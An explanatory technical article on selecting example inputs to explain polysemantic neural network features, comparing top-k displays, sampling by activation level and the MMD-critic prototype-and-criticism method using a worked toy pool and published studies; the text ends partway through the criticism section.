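# Prototypes, criticisms and diverse examples for explaining polysemantic network features

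## What does a display of top-activating examples show?

Prototypes, criticisms and diverse subsets are ways of describing a large collection through a few of its real members. They come from explainable AI, where researchers usually apply them to whole datasets. Interpretability researchers face a similar task on a smaller scale when they try to find out what one unit of a neural network responds to. Thousands of inputs may activate the unit, but a reader will look through perhaps ten or twenty, so researchers usually show the ones that activate it most strongly.

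### Units and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a fixed function to produce its activation. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a separate activation at every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. Anyone who saw that pattern would guess that the neuron has to do with blue.

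Many neurons are not so tidy, and researchers now often study the units of a second network instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the vector $x$ of activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

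Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the latent activations, so only a few latents are above zero at any token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single concept.

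A *feature* here is a neuron or latent whose activation we want to explain. An *activating example* of a feature is an input, usually a short text excerpt or an image, on which the feature's activation exceeds zero or some chosen threshold.

### From a corpus to a description

To make a top-k display, a program runs the network over many excerpts from a corpus, records the feature's activation at every token, ranks the excerpts by their highest activation and keeps the top k. For one latent of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the website Neuronpedia, which publishes such displays, lists a corpus of 12,288 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 1.6 million tokens of web text. Templeton and colleagues showed excerpts from the top 20 for each latent and coloured every token by the strength of the activation, from white to deep orange. The reader looks for what the coloured words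 have in common. This is easy for one latent because nearly every excerpt contains the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge".

There are decent reasons to start with the top-activating examples. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model and argued that large activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. Large activations can also be more specific, which makes a latent easier to interpret. For one latent that responds to Arabic script, Arabic made up 98% of the tokens where its activation was above 5, but only 25% of those where it was barely active.

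Nobody can read displays for millions of latents, so the reader is now often a language model. The practice became popular with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) treats inference from activating examples as one of two main approaches to explaining SAE latents, the other being to start from a concept and search for latents associated with it. In 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, described a simple format in which the prompt contains the excerpts, with special marks around the tokens that activate the feature. In one set of excerpts, the marks enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would answer "idioms", and a model might too.

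A second model can then grade the description. In a test called detection, it receives the description and a mix of excerpts and picks out the ones it expects to activate the feature. The description therefore acts as a kind of classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case but also includes many uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature, while "stop after don't" includes only activating cases but misses every "won't stop".

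A single score for a single feature is weak evidence that its description is right. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description and the wording. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. In one test, the grading model predicts the activation token by token. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in that test's scores, against less than 7% for the SAE's design.

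A display also shows only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the output. EleutherAI found a latent that activates on assorted function words and punctuation, with no visible pattern in the preceding tokens. The explainer model could explain it only after receiving a list of the words that the latent makes more likely as the next token ("her", "she", "herself"). Choosing better examples may not help explain a feature like this.

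### Senses, facets and outliers

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, is the classic example of a feature that no single description fits. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rule out a hidden property shared by cats and cars, because images optimized to excite the unit contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or shiny car fronts.

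Such a feature is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to two or more unrelated kinds of input, called *senses*. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour for both concepts, which no display of examples can establish. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over a combination of them.

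A neuron can also respond to varied images within one sense. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) note that a neuron for bell peppers has to respond to green, red and orange ones. They call these variations *facets*, and a display that omits the green peppers is a smaller failure than one that omits a whole sense, such as the cars. It is not always clear whether two groups of images are facets or separate senses. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows unit 4e:55 responding to cats, foxes and cars. Cat faces and fox faces look like two facets of one sense, with cars as a second sense. Cat legs could be a third sense or another facet of "cat". Olah and colleagues (2020) list them separately, but one could argue either way, and any method that counts senses has to decide such cases.

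An *outlier activation* is an activating example that resembles no other activating example of the feature. *Feature Visualization* includes a possible case, a unit that responds mainly to the texture of dog fur but is also activated by an image of a spoon. Whether the spoon is an outlier depends on what "resembles" means. It is an outlier if the examples are compared by the objects they show, because the others show dogs. It is not an outlier if they are compared by colour and texture, because the spoon is close enough to fur in both to activate the unit.

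Senses can also differ greatly in size. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Arabic is a *secondary sense* here, meaning any sense other than the most prominent one. Including it in a display means finding a few Arabic excerpts among a great many in other languages.

### The selection problem

The general question is which k examples from a pool of activating examples best explain the feature, given a measure of how similar any two examples are.

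Displays show few examples because attention is limited and model-written descriptions cost money. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that describing 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about \$1,300 with an open model, and longer prompts cost more. A pool of 1,000 examples has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets of size ten, too many to score. A selection method therefore needs a definition of "best" and a way to find a good subset without checking every one.

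Top-k selection uses the simplest definition of the best subset, the one with the highest total activation. It ignores similarity, so it can return ten near-copies of one sentence if they score highest. Some pipelines also sample from lower in the ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave its explainer models up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. But quartiles are also based only on activation, so examples from different quartiles can still be near-copies. Other definitions of "best" reward typical examples or varied ones. These goals conflict, since the most typical examples tend to resemble each other and the most varied set is likely to contain oddities. EleutherAI's view of a description as a classifier suggests judging a subset by how well a reader can use it to predict the feature's behavior on new inputs.

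Any definition that uses similarity needs a numerical measure of it. The usual approach is to represent each example as a vector, called an *embedding*, so that similar examples have nearby vectors. For instance, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) turns a feature's excerpts into sentence embeddings and groups them into several concepts. The choice of embedding matters a lot. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note that distances between raw inputs reveal something about the data but little about the model, which is why newer methods often measure distance inside the network.

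A *kernel* is a function $K(x, y)$ that gives the similarity of two examples as a number and behaves like an inner product of two vectors. In practice this means two things. $K(x, y)$ equals $K(y, x)$, and for any examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any weights $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) \ge 0.$$

The sum is the squared length of a weighted combination of vectors, so it cannot be negative. This condition allows a method to average similarities over whole sets of examples and treat the result as a distance between the sets.

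A *prototype* is a real example chosen because it represents many others. A *criticism* is a real example chosen from a region of the data that the prototypes represent badly. In a dataset of chair photographs, an ordinary four-legged wooden chair would make a good prototype, and a beanbag might be a criticism. Researchers devised this kind of selection to summarize datasets rather than network units. Poché and colleagues describe prototypes as samples that represent a dataset or a class within it, and observe that most methods choose them without using the model.

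A method built for plain datasets can also be applied to the activating examples of one feature. Each of these examples comes with an activation, which the method won't use unless someone modifies it to do so. The method also measures similarity with an embedding that may group examples differently from the way the feature does, as the spoon among the dogs suggests.

### A toy pool

An invented pool of ten excerpts illustrates how selection rules differ. Six excerpts belong to sense A (for example, lines from recipes), three belong to sense B (chess commentary), and one, C, is an outlier (part of a bus timetable).

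| Excerpt | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |

Each excerpt has similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with other excerpts of the same sense, and 0 with excerpts of different senses. C has similarity 0 with everything else. These numbers form a valid kernel because they are inner products of vectors. Each excerpt's vector is $\sqrt{0.8}$ times a unit vector shared by its sense, plus $\sqrt{0.2}$ times a unit vector of its own, with all the unit vectors at right angles to one another. The inner product of two different A vectors is then 0.8, that of any vector with itself is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and that of an A vector with a B vector is 0.

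With a budget of three, the top-k display consists of A1, A2 and A3, with activations 10, 9 and 8. A reader would conclude that the feature is about recipes. As the budget grows, the first B excerpt appears at k = 7, and C appears only at k = 10, when the display is the whole pool.

The pool is designed to be hard for top-k selection, because every A excerpt outranks every B excerpt. In real features, the senses can overlap in activation strength. *DUNE* (2026), which splits polysemantic image units into separate concepts, relies on this overlap and assumes that the different concepts will appear among the image regions with the highest activations. Where that holds, a long enough top-k list already contains the senses, and they only need to be sorted.

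There are 120 ways to choose three excerpts from the ten. Twenty contain only sense A, including the top-3 display. Another 81 contain at least one A and one B, and 18 of these also include C. Those 18 cover all three senses, but each gives a third of its space to an excerpt that makes up a tenth of the pool and about 3.5% of its total activation. A reader who sees A1, B1 and C side by side also can't tell which is the exception.

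## What do the top examples leave out, and does sampling lower activations recover it?

The top three examples in the toy pool are all recipes, so a reader would confidently draw the wrong conclusion. In 2021 researchers at Google ran into a similar problem with a real network.

### The BERT illusion

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of English Wikipedia, and online novels.

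Within any one dataset, neuron 221 looks easy to explain, but its top sentences follow a different pattern in each, even though the model is the same. Among the Quora questions, they ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among the question-answering passages, they begin with dates: on 16 June 2006 a football club announced talks about a stadium, and on 15 September 1940 a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, characters take things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

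To find out whether this was a fluke, the researchers collected the ten top sentences for randomly chosen neurons and asked annotators to look for patterns. A pattern could be anything that at least three of the ten sentences had in common, such as quoted speech or the phrase "coat of arms". As controls, the annotators also judged the ten top sentences for random directions, which are randomly weighted mixes of all 768 neurons, and sets of ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

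| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top sentences of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

So the top sentences really did have something in common, far more often than random sentences did. The trouble was that the pattern changed with the corpus. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. (That average probably rests on fewer than 25 neurons, since the counts for the separate corpora already add up to 25.)

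The second row of the table is arguably the most worrying, because the top sentences for a random mix of neurons looked just as meaningful as those for a single neuron, even though nobody expects such a mix to represent a concept. A clear pattern in a top-k display is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern, at least in this part of BERT.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of language. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region of the space in each corpus. Combining the corpora wouldn't necessarily help. The ranges of a neuron's top-ten activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten of the combined corpus would come entirely from one corpus, and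 the pattern from the other would not appear.

The second cause explains why there are patterns at all. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in some direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish this from a *global* concept, where moving in one direction from any starting point leads to more sentences about, say, mathematics. They compared how similar a direction's top sentences are to each other with how similar those sentences are to their nearest neighbours in the full space. If the pattern comes from neighbours, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). The score was higher for directions with a pattern, as predicted, but both scores are low, so it's not clear how much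 of the illusion this cause explains.

The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric accounted for 56 of them. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the furthest 1%, or even the furthest 10%.

The third cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns may have depended on the annotator's judgment.

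The neurons still showed more general regularities when the researchers looked at the whole range of activations. They split each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each common word appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. For 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four corpora, which would almost never happen by chance.

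The study is a limited guide to current practice because it covers one vector per sentence in the last layer of an old model, with only an informal look at two earlier layers. But one of its lessons applies to every method in this field, which is that a method can only select examples from the corpus it searches. In this study, no selection of Quora questions would have revealed the dated events.

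### Are SAE latents still polysemantic?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders partly to remove this kind of confusion, with partial success. When Templeton and colleagues read the activations of 50 random neurons and 50 random latents, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, while the latents were much easier to interpret.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They used Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, SAEs that Google had trained on it, and datasets whose texts or words had class labels. For each class, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of these units appeared on every class's list. With words labelled by part of speech (four classes), the share was about 38% for the model's own neurons and about 18% for an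 SAE with 16,000 latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents had even less overlap on all five datasets.

The measure covers only the units with the highest averages, and some latents are active on a lot of text whatever its class, so this result does not show that 18% of latents are polysemantic. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some track the position of a token in the text, and others track parts of speech or the beginning of a new topic. Such a latent could make the list for every class without having several senses like unit 4e:55's cats and cars. It is also hard to interpret from its activating examples, however they are chosen.

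Fereidouni and colleagues also have a finer measure, which compares how strongly a unit responds to each class. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the distributions of the unit's activation on the $k$ classes, $M$ their average, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The separability of the unit is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

If the unit responds in the same way to every class, $M$ equals each $f_i$ and $D$ is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, or the unit is active for only one class, $D$ is 1. On news articles with four topics, the average was 0.366 for neurons, 0.650 for the smaller SAE and 0.709 for the larger one. On texts labelled by emotion, the gain was smaller, from 0.322 for neurons to 0.431 and 0.446 for the two SAEs.

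The averages hide a lot of variation. Some of the latents the researchers plotted have a clearly separate activation range for each news topic, some have partly overlapping ranges, and some have ranges that coincide completely. The same is true of the neurons.

Leaving out weak activations can also cause the opposite mistake, making a feature look more divided than it is. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) studies a different type of autoencoder from the usual SAE. The strong examples for one of its latents form two separate groups, one with words like "world" and "global" and the other with words like "believe" and "feel". But the plot shows only the top examples, and the paper warns that the gap between groups in such a plot may be an illusion. Many weak examples may lie in between.

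### Showing examples from every level

If the top examples are unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to include some with lower activations, and there are two common ways to do this. An *interval display* divides the range of activations into bands of equal width, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, and shows a few excerpts from each. *Quantile sampling* divides the examples into groups of equal size, such as quartiles, and draws the same number from each. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer model 49 examples from different quantiles, and PRISM also samples its excerpts by percentile.

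The difference matters because activating examples are usually weak. The lowest interval may contain the large majority of the pool, while each quartile contains exactly a quarter. An interval display therefore gives a lot of space to the few strong examples, and quantile sampling better represents what the feature usually does.

In 2024 EleutherAI tested whether the remedy helps. A language model, Llama-3 70B, wrote descriptions of latents after seeing one of these selections:

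- the top 10, 20 or 40 examples
- 20 or 40 examples drawn at random from the top 200
- 10, 20 or 40 examples drawn at random from the whole pool
- a mixture of 20 from the top 200 and 20 from the whole pool

The team then tested each description on 50 activating examples, five from each tenth of the activation range, mixed with 20 excerpts that don't activate the latent. For GPT-2, descriptions based only on top examples did worse than those based on the whole pool. They were too narrow, fitting the strongest examples well but missing the weaker ones.

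This is decent evidence for sampling widely, but it doesn't show that sampling reveals secondary senses. As EleutherAI points out, descriptions score higher when the examples used to write them resemble the test examples, and this test included every activation level. A description could also score higher by being slightly vaguer. "Bridges and landmarks" will match more weak examples than "the Golden Gate Bridge", even if the feature has only one sense.

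*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) illustrates current practice well. The researchers record each latent's activations on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each example is one token with up to 32 tokens before it. The explainer model writes a single sentence based on at most 30 examples, ten from the top and five from each quartile. A second model must then distinguish up to 50 activating examples, also spread over the quartiles, from 50 inactive ones.

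The score is the probability that the second model ranks a random activating example above a random inactive one, so guessing gets 0.5. For randomly chosen latents in ordinary SAEs on eight language models, the average scores were between 0.70 and 0.83. In a harder version of the test, the inactive examples came from text where a similar latent was active, and the averages fell to between 0.64 and 0.71. So even with examples from all levels, many descriptions are too imprecise to distinguish a latent from similar ones. The one-sentence limit also makes polysemantic latents harder to describe. If the 30 examples include recipes and chess, the explainer has to fit both into one sentence or drop one.

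### Describing each level separately

Another approach is to describe each activation level separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) does this for image classifiers. The method uses images in which people have marked the regions that show each concept, such as sky, street or the color blue. Earlier methods took the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and found the concept whose marked regions overlapped most with them. Later versions of those methods allowed short formulas, such as "street AND NOT car".

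La Rosa and colleagues extended the search to the whole range. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Collect all the nonzero activations over the dataset.
2. Split them into five bands with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that groups nearby values. The researchers preferred this to percentiles because a percentile cut can fall in the middle of the activations for one concept.
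3. For each band, take the set $M$ of image positions whose activation falls in the band. For each candidate formula of up to three concepts, take the set $S$ of positions that satisfy it.
4. Keep the formula with the largest overlap, $|M \cap S| / |M \cup S|$.

The number of possible formulas is very large, and an existing search method took over an hour per neuron. A new shortcut for estimating the overlap reduced this to under two minutes.

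In the last layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier, the lowest activation band had a generic formula, such as "black OR blue OR grey", for 93% of neurons. Untrained networks got the same kind of formula, so the method produces such formulas when a neuron isn't recognizing anything in particular. The second band had a generic formula for 37% of neurons, and the top three bands almost never did.

At higher activations, the researchers saw two kinds of neuron. Some become more specific as the activation grows, like unit 455, which responds to streets in narrower and narrower contexts. Others respond to unrelated concepts at different activation levels, like unit 368, which responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

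Real neurons of this second kind resemble the toy pool, and they seem to be common. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found that 31% of neurons are polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across every activation band and found that about 85% were polysemantic, while the other 15% or so responded to related concepts at every level.

The jump from 31% to 85% is probably somewhat overstated. Five formulas contain up to 15 concepts, compared with up to three in one formula, so there are many more chances for an unrelated concept to appear. The formulas also fit loosely, with an average overlap of only 0.09 in the highest band, and the researchers acknowledge that judging which concepts are related is subjective. Still, it would take a lot of error to bring the figure down to 31%, and the examples suggest that a display of top images leaves out a good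 deal for many of these neurons.

### Do weak activations matter?

Researchers disagree about whether weak activations are noise. If they are, a display that leaves them out might lose little.

The case for ignoring weak activations comes mostly from SAEs. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well the descriptions of four clearly described latents fitted about 1,000 activating excerpts each, from 0 (unrelated to the text) to 3 (an exact fit for the highlighted words). Strong activations got high scores, and the scores fell as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responds weakly to other bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations not to mean much, and say that setting them to zero can make a latent more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. Like Bricken and colleagues, they also think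 the largest activations matter most to the model.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. They also found that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top ones and can't be reliably predicted from them. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

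La Rosa and colleagues removed the activations in one band at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction.

| Activations removed | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |
| Band 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Band 2 | 12.9% |
| Band 3 | 12.3% |
| Band 4 | 11.6% |
| Band 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

Every band matters about equally, with the partial exception of the lowest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the top activations count. But the first row also supports the importance of the top activations. Removing the whole highest band, which includes the top 0.5%, changed only slightly more predictions than removing the top 0.5% alone, so that small group of very strong activations has about as much effect as an entire band of moderate ones.

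The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single strong activation has more effect than a single weak one, as Templeton and colleagues say, but there are many more weak ones, and their combined effect can be as large or larger. The top examples are enough to explain what a feature does when it is most active, but predicting what will happen when the feature is switched off requires the weaker ones too.

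The evidence that weak activations are noise comes mainly from ordinary neurons, which activate to some degree on every input. SAE latents are zero most of the time and may behave differently. However, EleutherAI found that weak activations fit a latent's description less well, especially in smaller SAEs, which is consistent with noise.

Low ratings could also come from a secondary sense, and the ratings of Templeton and colleagues don't separate that case from noise. Suppose a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to chess commentary. Each chess excerpt would get a 0 because the description doesn't fit it, and so would each random excerpt. To distinguish them, someone would have to check whether the low-scoring excerpts resemble one another more than random excerpts do, as they should if they share a secondary sense. None of the methods so far makes that comparison.

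### The limits of sampling by level

Sampling by activation level works well when a feature's different senses activate it at different levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) bases its method on this assumption. For each concept, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation and assigns the concept a range around the mean. A wider range includes more of the concept's examples but also more examples of other concepts.

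How well this can work depends on the distance between the means. Suppose that two equally common senses have bell-shaped activations with the same standard deviation, and we guess the sense of an example from its activation alone. With the means four standard deviations apart, the best possible guess is wrong 2% of the time. At two standard deviations it is wrong 16% of the time, and at one, 31%. If the means coincide, the activation says nothing at all about the sense, and we might as well toss a coin. Some of the latents that Fereidouni and colleagues plotted look like this last case. (Of course, some of them may simply respond to something that all the news topics share, like a word form that is common everywhere.)

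Suppose we divide the toy pool's activations, which run from 2 to 10, into three intervals of equal width and pick one excerpt at random from each. The lowest interval contains the three chess excerpts and the bus timetable, and the other two contain only recipes. The display then includes chess 75% of the time, the timetable 25% of the time, and never both. This is much better than the top-3 display, which never includes either. But three excerpts picked at random from the whole pool include chess 71% of the time, which is almost as often.

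Shuffling the ten activations among the ten excerpts makes a recipe no more likely to have a high activation than a line of chess commentary. Any selection rule based only on activations then amounts to a random draw, so top-3, one per interval and random selection all include chess 71% of the time.

For larger pools the calculation is simple. If a sense has share $p$ of the pool, one random draw misses it with probability $1 - p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability

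$$(1-p)^k$$

If a sense makes up 5% of the examples being sampled, 20 random draws will miss it entirely with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

| Share of the sense | 10 draws | 20 draws | 30 draws | 40 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% | 1% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 67% | 299 |

The middle columns give the chance of missing the sense completely. It takes about $3/p$ draws to be 95% sure of seeing a sense at least once.

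Quartile sampling improves on these numbers less than one might expect. Let the sense have shares $p_1, \dots, p_4$ in the four quartiles, with average $p$, and take five draws from each. The chance of missing it is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} (1-p_j)^5 \le (1-p)^{20}$$

because the product of several numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Quartile sampling is therefore never worse than 20 random draws. For a sense with a 5% share, the best case is that all its examples fall in one quartile, where they make up 20%. Five draws from that quartile miss the sense with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, so the gain over random sampling is three percentage points. The ten top examples in the current protocol help only if the sense also appears at the top.

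Interval displays are less predictable. A rare sense is certain to appear if it has an interval to itself. But suppose a display shows two excerpts from each of ten intervals, and 80% of the pool lies in the lowest one. A sense with a 5% share that sits entirely in that interval makes up 6.25% of it. Two draws miss it 88% of the time, far more often than 20 random draws from the whole pool would.

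Even when an example of the sense appears, the reader has to recognize it as one. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted a pattern only if it covered at least three sentences, which seems a sensible minimum. For a sense with a 5% share, 20 random draws contain three or more examples only about 8% of the time. Much more often they contain one or two chess excerpts among 18 or 19 recipes, and a reader who has just concluded that the feature is about recipes is likely to dismiss them as noise.

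## How does the MMD-critic method choose prototypes and criticisms?

Sampling by activation level ignores what the excerpts are about, whereas MMD-critic compares the examples with each other and doesn't use their activations. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, designed MMD-critic to summarize large datasets. They worried that people over-generalize from typical examples, so the method picks prototypes first and then adds criticisms.

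### Measuring how well a subset matches the pool

To check whether a subset $S$ of $m$ examples represents a pool of $n$ examples, we could pick a function that gives each example a number, such as the length of the excerpt, and compare its average over the pool with its average over the subset. A large gap means that the subset is unrepresentative in that respect. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap for any function in a certain class. The class depends on the kernel $K$ and roughly consists of functions that give similar examples similar values, with a cap on their overall size.

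Nobody has to search through these functions, because the kernel gives the answer directly:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} K(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} K(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the pool, the second is twice the average similarity between the pool and the subset, and the third is the average similarity within the subset. If the examples are represented as vectors whose inner products are the kernel values, the expression is the squared distance between the average vectors of the pool and the subset.

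In the toy pool, each recipe has similarity 1 with itself and 0.8 with the five other recipes, or 5 in total. Each line of chess commentary has a total of 2.6, and the bus timetable has a total of 1. The first term is therefore (6 × 5 + 3 × 2.6 + 1)/100 = 0.388. For the top-3 display, the average similarity between the pool and the subset is 0.5 and the average similarity within the subset is 0.867, so

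$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.388 - 2(0.5) + 0.867 = 0.255.$$

An average random choice of three excerpts gets 0.159, so by this measure the top-3 display is a worse summary than a random one.

Choosing a subset to minimize MMD was not a new idea in 2016. *Super-Sampling with a Reservoir* uses it to find a small sample that can stand in for a large one when estimating averages. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a reading group on the MMD-critic paper, compares the prototype step to kernel herding, an earlier technique that picks points one at a time so that their averages approximate those of a whole distribution. Kim and colleagues' contribution was to treat the small sample as an explanation for people to read, and to add a second set of examples that shows where the sample represents the data poorly.

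### Choosing the prototypes

The first term of MMD² is the same for every subset, so minimizing MMD² is equivalent to maximizing the other two terms with their signs reversed:

$$J(S) = \underbrace{\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} K(x_i,x_j)}_{\text{relevance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} K(x_i,x_j)}_{\text{redundancy}}$$

The relevance term rewards examples that resemble much of the pool, and the redundancy term penalizes examples that resemble one another. By convention, $J$ is 0 for the empty set.

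Checking every subset is hopeless for a large pool, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search:

1. Start with no prototypes.
2. For each example not yet chosen, calculate what $J$ would be if it joined the set.
3. Add the example that gives the highest $J$.
4. Repeat until the set has the desired size.

Choosing ten prototypes from a pool of 1,000 takes only 9,955 such calculations.

The table shows the value of $J$ after each possible addition in the toy pool.

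| Step | Add a recipe (A) | Add chess (B) | Add the timetable (C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.80 | A |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.100 | B |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.169 | 0.240 | A |

The method picks a recipe first because recipes have the most neighbours. At the second step, another recipe would be just as relevant, but the penalty for redundancy is large enough that a chess excerpt scores much higher. The third pick is another recipe. Two recipes and one chess excerpt are close to the pool's proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. MMD² is now 0.059, the lowest value for any of the 120 possible sets of three, so in this case the greedy search finds the best set.

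This is a clear improvement on top-k selection, since a reader of three prototypes sees that the feature responds to chess. However, the method ignores how strongly each excerpt activates the feature, so it ranks the recipe with activation 10 no higher than the one with activation 5. All six recipes tie, and we can break the tie by taking A1 and then A2. If we shuffled the activations, the method would choose the same kinds of excerpt. It therefore avoids the problem that interval displays have when two senses activate the feature at the same level, but its prototypes don't show which inputs activate the feature most.

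The prototypes tend to match the proportions of the pool, so a small group is represented only when the number of prototypes is large enough. With four prototypes, a third recipe and the timetable tie at $J$ = 0.330. Whether the timetable is a prototype or a candidate for criticism can therefore depend on the number of prototypes, which is chosen in advance.

### Finding the criticisms

The function that produces the largest gap between the two averages also shows *where* the subset misrepresents the pool. This is the witness function. Up to a constant factor, it is

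$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} K(x,x_j)$$

This is the average similarity of $x$ to the pool minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive when examples like $x$ are more common in the pool than among the prototypes, and negative when they are less common.

Kim and colleagues took this use of the witness function from statistical model criticism, which looks for the places where a fitted model fits its data badly. Lloyd and Ghahramani's *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015) compares real data with data generated by a fitted model, and uses the witness function to find where the model most misrepresents the real data. MMD-critic uses the prototypes in place of the model.

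MMD-critic looks for the examples where the witness function is furthest from zero in either direction. From the examples that are not prototypes, it chooses a set $C$ of criticisms that maximizes

$$\sum_{l\in C} |f(x_l)| \;+\; \log\det K_{C,C}$$

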